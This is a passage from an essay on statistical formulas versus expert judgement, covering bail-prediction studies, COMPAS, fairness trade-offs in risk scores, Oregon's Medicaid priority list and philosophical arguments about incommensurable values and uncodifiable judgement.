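The table's second column of figures comes from a method called *bootstrapping*. Researchers fit a formula to an expert's past forecasts to imitate how she weighs the evidence, then use it in her place. The formula contains no information about the outcome beyond what her forecasts reflect. Yet when 29 clinical psychologists tried to tell psychosis from neurosis, the formulas were more accurate than 26 of the psychologists they imitated. A formula applies the expert's usual policy every time, while she applies it unevenly, perhaps because she is tired or still thinking about the last patient.

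Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein gave this problem a name in their book *Noise* (2021). *Noise* is unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same, whether it comes from two people or from one person on two days. Bias is an average error in one direction. When one measures error by squaring each miss and taking the average,

overall error = bias² + noise².

Suppose a group of forecasters overestimate a risk by 3 points on average, and their individual forecasts scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 4. Their mean squared error is 3² + 4² = 25. Removing the bias would reduce it to 16, and removing the noise would reduce it to 9.

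The book reports a study in which 208 American federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 imaginary cases. The average sentence was 7 years, and two judges picked at random differed by 3.8 years on average. At an insurance company, executives expected two underwriters who priced the same risk to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. These errors don't cancel out, because a prisoner who gets three years too many isn't helped when another gets three years too few.

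Noise is the most serious objection in this literature to the judgement that Arendt and Weizenbaum wanted to protect. A defendant whose sentence depends on which judge was available has grounds for complaint even if nobody knows what the right sentence was. But a formula that removes noise can still be biased, and can spread that bias more widely. If SOFA's kidney points overstate the risk for Black patients, as Miller and colleagues suspected, every hospital that uses the score will make the same mistake, whereas doctors working without it might have made different ones.

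### Bail in New York

Most of these comparisons had a flaw that matters greatly in court. Researchers could observe how admitted students performed, but not how rejected ones would have. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; journal article 2018) tried to correct for this in a study of bail. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, so the decision was supposed to depend entirely on a prediction.

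The researchers took all arrests in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013 and selected the 758,027 cases in which a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant. They set aside about 203,000 for a final check and divided the rest into 443,751 cases for building the model and 110,938 for testing it. The model used the current charge, the defendant's criminal record, including missed court dates, and the defendant's age. It used no other demographic facts. The model was built from *gradient-boosted decision trees*, a series of small flowcharts that each correct errors left by the earlier ones. To decide how complex to make it, the researchers tried different settings on four-fifths of the building data and checked them on the remaining fifth.

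Judges released 73.6% of defendants, of whom 15.2% missed a court date. The model predicted that 62.6% of the riskiest 1% would miss court. Judges released nearly half of this group, and 56.3% of those released did miss court. That rate may be lower than predicted because judges recognised some of the safer defendants in the group. Even so, the people they released from it missed court almost four times as often as all released defendants.

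A judge might have known the risk and thought it worth taking. The researchers tested this by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, who saw similar defendants because courts assigned cases according to who was working that day. If all judges ranked defendants correctly by risk and differed only in how much risk they accepted, the stricter ones would jail everyone the lenient ones jailed, plus the riskiest of the rest. Judges in the second most lenient fifth detained more defendants than the most lenient fifth, and could have made all these extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

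This comparison also helps with the missing outcomes. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 14 of them miss court, while a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100 and 12 miss court. The model can then select 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. If 5 of those 10 had missed court, 9 of the remaining 80 missed court, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 80. Every outcome in this calculation is on record, because the model only selects from people the lenient judge released. In the real data, stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth of judges and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. If they had followed the model's ranking, they could have achieved the same reduction by jailing 6.3 points more, or a 32.9% reduction by jailing the full 13 points more.

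The study's most famous estimates rest on a bolder assumption, that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. The researchers needed it because a model that ranked everyone would release some people whom judges had jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done. Under this assumption, the model could have cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed 41.8% fewer people without more missed court dates. If judges jailed people because of warning signs that never entered the records, these figures are too high. The researchers tried much more pessimistic assumptions and still found gains.

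They also checked whether the gains undermined other aims. Rearrests fell in every category of crime, including violent crime, and a suitable ranking could also reduce the share of Black and Hispanic defendants in jail. A second dataset covered 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, where most judges also had to consider new crimes. There, the model could have cut failures of either kind by 18.8% or detentions by 24.5%. A conventional regression also beat the judges, though the machine-learning model's gains were about 25% larger.

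Bootstrapping worked here too. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions and found that it did much better than the judges. When a judge departed from her usual practice, perhaps because of her mood or a defendant's clothes, the departure more often made her decision worse than better.

These results are simulated. The researchers wrote that the figures were not a proposal to let algorithms decide, and that judges given such forecasts might not follow them.

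### When the best forecast is poor

A study of COMPAS, a commercial risk score, became the main evidence against optimism about statistical rules. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked online workers to predict which of 1,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would reoffend within two years. The workers had no legal training and read only a few lines about each defendant. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. A typical worker did slightly worse, but the pooled answers of twenty workers were right about 67% of the time. A formula that used only age and number of previous convictions was equally accurate.

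Critics took this as proof that the score was worthless. *Psychological AI* cites it to show that a secret formula with more than 130 variables predicted no better than poorly paid amateurs. COMPAS's developer replied that most of those variables concern a defendant's needs and that the risk score uses only six inputs. If so, the comparison is weaker evidence about the value of complexity, but the score was still only 65% accurate.

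Lin, Jung, Goel and Skeem repeated the experiment under the same conditions in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got almost the same result. But Dressel and Farid had told the workers after each answer whether it was right, and judges rarely find out so quickly. When Lin and colleagues removed this feedback, people fell further behind the algorithms. Algorithms also did better than people when both had more information, and in the three other datasets the researchers tried.

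The original experiment therefore doesn't show that people can match formulas in practice. It better supports Dawes, since a two-variable formula did as well as a commercial product, and averaging many people's answers removed some of the noise in them. The people and the formulas were both wrong about a third of the time.

Even that accuracy depends on what counts as reoffending, because a model can predict arrests or convictions well and still be wrong about who committed a crime. Most such scores learn from arrests, which depend partly on where the police look. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* describes a 2025 model that learned from convictions instead, to avoid copying bias in police data. Its developers accept that it misses undetected crimes and those that never lead to a conviction.

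The Fragile Families Challenge tested how much predictions improve with better data. Its organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 American families, collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 that the best models explained only about a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about a twentieth in the other four outcomes. The models were barely more accurate than a regression on four variables that an expert had chosen.

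No experts made forecasts in the Challenge, so its result is no evidence that a social worker would have done better. A dean had made a similar complaint to Dawes, noting that the admissions formula had a correlation of only .4 with later ratings, against .2 for the committee. "Twice nothing is nothing," the dean wrote. Dawes answered that explaining 16% of the variation (the square of the correlation) was better than explaining 4%, and asked why anyone supposed that the other 84% was predictable at all.

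His answer works for admissions, where a university must fill a fixed number of places. The dean's point is stronger when an institution can decline to act on a forecast. If neither a formula nor a social worker can reliably predict which children will come to harm, the formula's slight advantage does not justify removing a child from home on the basis of its prediction.

### Broken legs

Meehl himself gave the best-known reason for sometimes ignoring a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Nobody would stick to the 90%. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are rare, and perhaps nobody in the data had one. Its designers could add them, but it might still omit other reasons for him to stay at home, such as having the flu or a daughter just back from abroad. It takes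 a little judgement to see that such a fact matters when no rule mentions it.

Experts may see too many cases as exceptions to a formula. Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 80 right. An expert who reverses ten of them at random will, on average, spoil eight correct predictions and fix two wrong ones. To improve on the formula, more than half of the predictions she reverses must be wrong, even though only a fifth of all its predictions are.

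Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023; journal version 2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured how often judges manage this. They studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Before each decision, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The system recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new-arrest risk. The report also included facts not used in the scores, including details of the charge and any signs of mental illness. Judges went against 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

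A judge might override the score only because she wants to release more people overall. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the score would have produced at the same release rate. To do this, they again had to estimate how some jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Because the court assigned cases almost at random, they could plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, then extend the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for the full group.

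On average, judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the score at the same release rate. About 90% of the judges did worse than the score, and nearly 70% would have done better to choose their overrides at random. The other 10% did better than the score, which suggests that some people can recognise when a case has unusual facts that the score misses, even if most cannot.

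The better and weaker judges had similar politics and years of experience, and they overrode the score about equally often for defendants with similar records. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges said they gave more to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and were more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

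The weaker judges also overreacted to individual cases. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they released fewer defendants, even though that case was not evidence about the next defendant. A graph in *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary of the research from the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows their release rate falling by about 12 percentage points within two work periods. The better judges did not react this way.

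A court could not easily limit overrides to the judges who predict better than the score. Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the score, but their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably. The judges also had little chance to learn anything the report left out. They usually decided before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant, and the hearing itself took less than five minutes by video. A judge who questions people at length might discover more facts that justify overriding the score, or might react to more misleading details.

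Evidence from other fields is mixed but leans the same way. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. They also cite Abaluck and colleagues, who found that most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat were not justified by measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. They may know when a guideline doesn't fit, or they may just be overconfident.

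### What happens in working courts

There is little field evidence so far that giving judges a risk score improves their decisions, even if the score ranks defendants better than most judges do. Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the judge received a risk assessment in some cases but not in others. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), they report that the assessment did not make cash bail decisions more accurate. They also estimate that automatically following its recommendations would have produced worse decisions than the judge's own.

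This result does not necessarily contradict the other bail studies, because they made a different comparison. Kleinberg and colleagues and Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges or algorithms ranked defendants better at a given release rate. The Wisconsin trial tested whether the recommendations were right as issued, which depends on both the ranking and the thresholds that officials chose. Even when the ranking is good, a badly placed threshold can lead to cash bail recommendations for many people who would have returned to court without it. The trial also covered only one county and one simple scoring system, which may have been weaker than New York's model.

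In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on the Wisconsin research, D'Amour (2025) identifies missing outcomes as the central difficulty. Randomising who sees the score helps, but researchers still can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

Recommendations can also change decisions without adding information. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that Kentucky judges changed their bail decisions when recommendations accompanied the risk predictions, even though the predictions stayed the same. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that a lenient recommendation made lenient bail 30–40% more common in marginal cases. She suggests that judges may expect less blame for a release that goes badly if the system recommended it.

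Fear of blame can also make judges more likely to follow an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a contested election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so voters' attention made the judges follow the score more often without helping them use it better.

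The case for formulas is therefore strongest when they are used to rank people by a risk that someone can later check. At that task, formulas usually match experts and often beat them, and most experts who override them do harm. The case that a court gains by adopting a formula is weaker, because the gain also depends on the thresholds used and on how judges respond.

### Decisions that are only partly predictions

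Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the law requires judges to base that decision only on a prediction. They warned against extending their result to sentencing, where judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse, which the data don't measure. A model that forecasts reoffending better than a judge could still lead to worse sentences. Kleinberg and colleagues made the same criticism of earlier research on hiring and admissions, in which a formula might do better than experts on the one outcome researchers had measured but worse on others that employers or universities cared about.

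Dawes thought formulas could help even where nobody could measure the outcome. A graduate school might want students who will have fulfilling careers, but even if it could define a fulfilling career, it could not check for twenty years. It can still rate applicants on what probably helps, such as intelligence and past achievement, and add up the ratings with equal weights. This challenges the argument that computers can weigh unlike things only where there is a final score to learn from, because people choose the weights in Dawes's formula.

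His main example was a dispute over ammunition in Denver. In 1974 the police wanted to replace their standard bullets with hollow-point ones, which they said were better at stopping someone from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that the new bullets would cause worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated the question of what a bullet ought to achieve from the question of how each bullet performed. They put the first question to policymakers, whose answers reduced to three aims: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and sparing bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these aims without having to judge how much each aim mattered.

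The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal. The highest-scoring bullet stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to cause serious injury or endanger bystanders. It was also less likely to injure than the bullet the police had wanted, and the city council adopted it.

Much of this success came before anyone chose the weights. Dawes noted that all but eight of the bullets were worse than some other bullet in both stopping power and harm, or worse in one and equal in the other. Any sensible weighting would have ruled out those inferior bullets. To choose among the remaining eight, the city had to decide how much extra danger to a police officer was worth accepting to reduce harm to the person he shot, and giving the three aims equal weight was one way to decide.

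## The value choices inside a calculation

Before Denver could choose among the last eight bullets it was considering, someone had to decide how much an officer's safety counted against a suspect's injuries. Bail also requires a value judgement, even though New York law made it depend on a forecast. Suppose a machine could predict with certainty what defendants would do if released. A judge would no longer make mistakes about that, but if the machine predicted that a man accused of shoplifting would miss his hearing, she would still have to decide whether that was a good enough reason to keep him in jail for weeks.

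Moor wanted to reserve questions about basic goals and values for people. But these questions are easy to miss, because the people who build a score have often answered some of them before anyone uses it.

### What to predict

American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used program, which ranked patients by the likely cost of their care. Cost is a convenient proxy for illness, since sick people generally need more treatment and insurers already record what they pay. But Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on them, and they were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They estimated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving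 extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Cost was the wrong proxy for this purpose from the start. The program predicted costs accurately, but even a perfect forecast would have ranked a sick patient who couldn't get to a doctor below a healthier one who could. This failure didn't require anyone to game the score, as people do under Goodhart's law.

Forecasting costs might be right for an insurer that mainly wants to control its spending, but one that wants to help the sickest people should forecast illness. Someone has to choose between those aims, and then decide what counts as illness. The researchers compared patients partly by their number of active chronic conditions, which is a closer measure of need than spending. But a plain count treats mild asthma and heart failure as equal, and a doctor who weighted them differently would be making another choice about what matters.

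### What a threshold implies

Suppose a court has settled on a target and wants to know only whether a defendant will commit a violent crime before trial. Let p be the probability that he will if released. Let C1 be the cost of jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble, and C2 the cost of releasing someone who commits a crime. The expected cost of jailing him is (1 − p) × C1, and the expected cost of releasing him is p × C2. Jailing him has the lower expected cost when

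p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2).

If a court thinks a wrongful release is four times as bad as a wrongful detention, the risk threshold for detention is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. If it thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. A court with the first view would detain a defendant whose risk is 0.35, and a court with the second would release the same defendant, even if both courts use the same software and accept its forecast.

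The formula can also be used to work out the value judgement that a threshold implies. A court that jails everyone with a risk above 0.1 is acting as if a wrongful release were nine times as bad as a wrongful detention, whether or not anyone there has considered the ratio. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. He was writing about convictions, but if a court applied his ratio to bail, its threshold would be 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.91, and it would jail almost nobody. Even the riskiest 1% of defendants in the New York bail study had an average risk well below that, and the study measured only the risk of missing court.

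Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, derive the same rule differently. They count each violent crime prevented as a benefit of 1 and subtract c for every person detained, including those who would have offended. The best rule is then to detain when the risk exceeds c. Detaining someone who would have offended brings a net gain of 1 − c, which the court loses if it releases him. So C1 is c and C2 is 1 − c, and the two versions agree.

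Their version requires c to be less than 1, so it assumes that preventing a violent crime that is certain to happen is always worth a detention. That is easy to accept for violent crime but much harder to accept for a missed hearing. If weeks in jail do more harm than a missed hearing, c is greater than 1, and the court should release the shoplifter however accurate the forecast is.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also assume that all violent crimes have the same cost and that all detentions have the same cost. They note that both assumptions can be relaxed, but that the costs for each person are often difficult to estimate. *Binary Choice under Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment* (2020) lets the costs vary with the defendant's characteristics, and lists costs of detention to the defendant's family and employer as well as to the defendant.

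Suppose that jailing a single mother by mistake is three times as harmful as jailing a childless man, because her children would go into care. If the harm counts as 1 for him and 3 for her, and a wrongful release counts as 4 in either case, the risk above which a court should jail him is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2, and the threshold for her is 3 ÷ 7, or about 0.43. If each has a risk of 0.35, the court would jail only him. Many people would accept that. But detention also causes people to lose wages, and a court that counted this harm would give a banker a higher threshold than an unemployed man, so at some levels of risk it would jail only the poorer of the two. A court that counts the harm to children but not the lost wages is deciding which harms may affect a person's liberty, and it can't settle that question with a forecast.

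### Mistakes that fall on different groups

The weight of an error may also depend on who suffers it. In 2016, the journalist Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County. They found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more than twice as likely as White defendants to have been labelled risky. Defenders of COMPAS answered, also correctly, that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

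Suppose, for example, that two groups each have 100 defendants. In both groups, 60% of those with a high score would offend if released, as would 20% of those with a low score. The court jails everyone with a high score.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scores | 50 | 25 |
| Low scores | 50 | 75 |
| Would offend | 40 | 30 |
| Would not offend | 60 | 70 |
| Jailed, would not have offended | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
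| Released, would offend | 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

The score means the same thing in both groups. Yet people who would not offend are more than twice as likely to go to jail in group A as in group B, and people who would offend are twice as likely to go free in group B as in group A.

The cause is the difference in *base rates*, the share of each group that would offend. Let b be a group's base rate, v the share of its jailed defendants who would have offended, and m the share of its would-be offenders whom the court releases. It follows from these definitions that

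share of non-offenders jailed = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − m).

For group A, the share of non-offenders jailed is (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 0.75, or 33%. If two groups have the same v and m but different base rates, this share must differ between them, unless v is 1, which means the court jails nobody by mistake.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions: a given score should mean the same in both groups, people who go on to offend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who do not. A score can meet all three only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close only if one of those is nearly true. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) concludes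 that "you can't have it all", and that changing an algorithm to improve matters can force difficult choices on the people with a stake in it.

A court can make the error rates for non-offenders equal by setting a higher threshold for group A. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that, among the rules that achieve this, the one that best protects the public has a separate threshold for each group. But the court could then treat two people with the same risk differently because of their race. A single threshold avoids this and prevents the most crime for a given cost of detention, but it leaves the error rates unequal. They found that the trade-off between safety and these kinds of fairness could be large in the Broward County data.

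Which complaint deserves more weight depends partly on why the base rates differ. If police arrest members of group A more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference comes from the measure, and a court that relies on it passes the unfairness on. The answer also depends on what happens to people with high scores. In the health programme, a high score brought extra help, so a healthy person wrongly given one lost very little. If a city offered high-risk defendants supervision or social services instead of jailing them, its errors would still be unequal but would do less harm.

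None of this is a reason to prefer a judge's unaided view. The proof by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan covers any method of assigning risk, including a group of people using their judgement. The same conflict exists in a courtroom with no computer, although it is harder to detect there because nobody writes down the probabilities.

### Oregon's list

A public health insurer with a limited budget has a harder comparison to make than a court weighing two possible mistakes about the same person, because it must compare benefits to different people, as unlike as a saved life and a straightened tooth. In 1989 the Oregon legislature created a Health Services Commission of five doctors, a public health nurse, a social worker and four people representing consumers and purchasers of care. The commission was to rank medical services by importance so that Medicaid, the public insurance programme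 for people on low incomes, could cover more people by covering fewer treatments. The legislature would pay for as much of the list as it could afford, starting from the top.

The commission first tried to calculate the order. It asked hundreds of specialists what would probably happen to patients with and without each treatment, and used a telephone survey of 1,001 Oregonians to put values on those outcomes. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to a 1992 study by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, explains that respondents rated limitations and symptoms from 0, "as bad as death", to 100, good health. The survey was adapted from an earlier scale from California, which starts at 1 for perfect health and subtracts points for each problem. A person with a cough loses 0.257. If he also spends most of the day in bed, he loses another 0.077, and if he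 can care for himself but do little else, another 0.061. That leaves 0.605, so ten years in this condition count as about six healthy years.

Dividing a treatment's cost by the healthy years it adds gives its cost per healthy year. Baron and Ubel (2001), in *Revising a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*, use two treatments to illustrate how this measure ranks them. The first costs $100 and adds a hundredth of a healthy year, while the second costs $10,000 and adds a whole one. Both cost $10,000 per healthy year, so they rank equally. If the first cost $90, it would rank higher.

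The resulting 1990 list put surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, either of which can kill, at about the same level as dental caps. DiPrete and Coffman, two officials who worked on the plan, recall in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that correcting teeth displaced by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. The ranking conflicted with every commissioner's judgement. The commissioners abandoned the formula, sorted treatments into 17 categories, ranked the categories largely by what the public had said was important, and then moved individual treatments up or down "by hand".

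The list was a poor test, though critics of calculation could take this as a clear victory for judgement. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the list with published estimates of cost-effectiveness and found a correlation of −0.08, about what one would expect from a random order. The 1991 list, made after the commissioners had applied their own judgement, matched the estimates better than the formula's list had, with a correlation of +0.39.

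The public's ratings may also have been faulty. Baron and Ubel describe an earlier survey about a pea-sized cyst on the hand that did not affect its use but caused mild pain about once a month. On a scale where 0 was as bad as death and 100 was perfect health, people rated life with the cyst at 92 on average. Taken literally, this means curing 13 such cysts does more good than saving a life, if the benefits last equally long. Few people would accept that conclusion, so the ratings probably don't reflect what people value.

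But the commissioners' reaction could also have been mistaken. Baron and Ubel asked 70 people to rate 16 treatments with the costs shown, then gave each person a ranking based on their own ratings. Forty-seven people wanted to change their ranking, and they tended to move up treatments with large benefits and high costs, as if they had stopped paying attention to cost. The tendency was weak, with an average correlation of only .11 between a treatment's cost and its promotion. Still, it suggests that a calculated ranking can look wrong to people even when it follows from their own answers.

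Better data would have fixed some of this, but it could not have settled whether a hundred tiny benefits are worth as much as one large one. The calculation counts them as equal. Some people think that a person in danger of death has a special claim on help, which no number of minor improvements to other people's lives can outweigh. The commissioners seem to have held something like this view. It concerns what people owe each other, which the survey of symptoms didn't cover.

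Oregon later returned to a formula and built its priorities into it. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) describes the system that took effect in 2008. Each category of care has a weight, from 100 for maternity care down to 1 for care that makes little difference. The commission multiplied this weight by the sum of the condition's impact ratings, by the treatment's effectiveness, and by how often patients need the treatment. For schizophrenia, this gives 75 × (8 + 4 + 4 + 0) × 3 × 1 = 3,600, and for a mild sprain, 5 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) × 2 × 0.1 = 2. Cost only breaks ties. The commissioners adjusted fewer than 5% of the lines by hand, compared with over 70% under the previous method. This suggests that the new formula reflected their priorities well, though it doesn't show that the priorities were right.

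### Goods without a common scale

Some philosophers think that no choice of weights could be right, because certain goods are *incommensurable*, meaning that they have no common scale of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* presents an argument for this from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A person can become a successful lawyer or a successful clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary would make the legal career better, but it doesn't seem to. So neither career is better, and they aren't equally good either.

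If Raz is right, the careers cannot both have scores that reflect their value, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. If both careers score 50, adding one point to the legal career puts it ahead, which is the result that seemed wrong.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that such options can still be compared, because they stand in a fourth relation, besides better, worse and equal, that she calls being "on a par". To compare the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, she imagines a long line of sculptors from Michelangelo down to a dreadful one, each slightly less creative than the one before. Mozart is plainly more creative than the last sculptor, so the two are comparable. One small step along the line cannot make comparison impossible, so Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo, although neither is more creative and they are not exactly equal.

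Others think these arguments reveal a problem with our words or knowledge rather than a fact about value. "Better" may be vague, as "bald" is, so that it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better. Or one career may be better without our knowing which. If "better" is vague or the careers are on a par, a precise score implies more than there is to know. If we are just ignorant, the score could be correct, but we would have trouble confirming it.

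Oregon's commissioners rejected the state's first list because they were certain that treating appendicitis mattered more than capping a tooth. They could be certain of that only if the two were comparable, so incommensurability does not explain why the list failed. The argument from incommensurability applies better to closer cases. In the 2008 system, contraception belongs to a category with a weight of 70, and hospice care to one with a weight of 65. Someone could reasonably deny that either is more important and also deny that they are equal, but a ranked list must still place one above the other.

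### Stating the trade-off

Defenders of calculation reply that anyone who decides makes a trade-off anyway. A judge who jails a defendant with a risk of 0.35 and releases a similar one with a risk of 0.25 acts as if a wrongful release were between about 1.9 and 3 times as bad as a wrongful detention. Her decisions imply a ratio even if she refuses to name one. If no single ratio fits her decisions, she is treating similar defendants differently, and nobody can see this until someone writes the numbers down.

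Raz answers the first part of this reply. Suppose a man indignantly refuses a large sum of money to leave his wife for a month. In Raz's view, part of being someone's companion is not putting a price on their company, so we would misunderstand the man's refusal if we inferred that her company is worth more to him than the money. Likewise, a person who chooses one of two options that are on a par hasn't shown that she values it more.

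But the husband can turn down the offer and keep his marriage. A health commission whose fixed budget cannot cover both hospice care and contraception has to choose, even if it refuses to compare them. Its choice may not reveal the true value of either, but it determines who goes without, and those people can reasonably ask how the commission made it.

Oregon's history supports the second part of the reply, that people can criticise a trade-off once someone has stated it. Federal lawyers objected that the survey might have brought public prejudice against disabled people into the ranking, in conflict with the Americans with Disabilities Act. They could object because the commission had explained where its values came from. The commissioners denied any bias but removed the survey results. DiPrete and Coffman report that the commissioners then relied more on their collective judgement, which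 brought back many of the public values they had removed. If those values contained a prejudice, it was now harder to find.

Fixed weights also protect against drift. Suppose a hospice and a contraception clinic are on a par, and would remain so if either became slightly worse. A legislature could justify replacing the hospice with a slightly worse clinic, and later justify replacing that clinic with a slightly worse hospice than the one it started with. Chang argues that when the reasons favour neither option, an individual can commit to one and so create a reason to stick with it. Oregon could defend its 70 and 65 in the same way. The weights can record a commitment that the commission made in public and can revise, rather than a fact about contraception and hospice care.

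A stated trade-off is most useful if the people it affects have some power to change it. Oregon's critics complained that the list rationed care only for the poor, who had little political influence, and by law even the legislature could not reorder it. A stated trade-off can also be easier to attack than an equally harsh unstated one. Other states had removed thousands of families from Medicaid with much less controversy.

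The federal government has given Oregon until January 1, 2027 to stop using the list to limit coverage. The Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of Intent* (2026) shows that the state was paying for 470 of the list's 641 lines in 2026. It acknowledges that some treatments below that cutoff meet the state's own definition of medical necessity but are denied for lack of funding. The state will cover some of these from 2027, which it expects to raise its payments to health plans by about 0.7%. Officials will then approve or refuse treatments according to medical necessity, using the list as a guide. Patients who are refused will hear that the treatment is unnecessary or outside the plan, whereas before they might have heard that the state had chosen to spend the money on something else.

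## Whether judgement can be learned from examples

Oregon can rely on a phrase such as "medical necessity" because doctors and officials can apply it to patients whom nobody described in advance. Many philosophers believe that no list of rules can fully state what a good decision requires, a claim called *uncodifiability*. Versions of it go back to Aristotle, and in the 1970s it became a standard argument against handing judgement to computers. Language models make the argument harder to apply, because developers train them on examples instead of writing a rule for each kind of case.

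### Why rules run out

The argument has four steps:

1. A good decision can depend on features of a case that no advance list includes.
2. Even when a rule covers a case, someone has to recognise that it does. A further rule for recognising such cases would also need someone to apply it, and so on without end. At some point a person must apply a rule without another rule to help.
3. Calculation only follows rules that someone has written down.
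4. Calculation therefore cannot replace judgement in decisions of this kind.

Aristotle supported the first step with his account of equity, which corrects a law where its general wording gives the wrong result. In the *Rhetoric* he imagined a law against wounding people with iron. A man wearing an iron ring who hits someone breaks this law as written, although he has not done what it was meant to punish. Legislators could add an exception for rings, but the same problem would arise with an iron buckle. Aristotle thought human affairs vary too much for any general statement to fit them all, however carefully it is drafted, and that a judge should decide as the lawmaker would have done if he had been there.

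The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy made a stronger claim. He argued that a rule can fail even if it lists the right features, because what a feature counts for depends on the others. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to give it back to you. If I then learn that you stole it from a library, it is no longer a reason. Dawes's formulas cannot express this, because they add the same number of points for a feature in every case. A formula with an extra term can. If 1 means yes and 0 means no, then

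reason to return the book to you = (5 × borrowed) − (5 × borrowed × stolen),

which gives 5 for an ordinary loan and 0 for a stolen book. But whoever writes this formula has to think of theft, and Dancy saw no end to the conditions that might matter.

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but cannot learn from instructions. A doctor, a judge or a statesman may know many excellent rules and still misapply them. Kant thought examples could sharpen judgement, and compared them to the frame that supports a child learning to walk.

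Kant's regress argument shows that something other than a rule has to end the regress, but not that it must be a mind. A vending machine accepts a coin of the right weight without needing a second rule for applying the first. A follower of Kant could answer that the machine isn't trying to get anything right. If it accepts a metal washer, its owner loses money, but the machine has not failed by any standard of its own. This is a reasonable answer, but it changes the subject from what machines can do to what they can be held responsible for.

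The first step, that rules will always leave some cases out, also doesn't show that people handle those cases well. Most of the judges who overrode a bail score did worse than the score, though each presumably thought she had seen something it didn't account for.

### Systems that learn from cases

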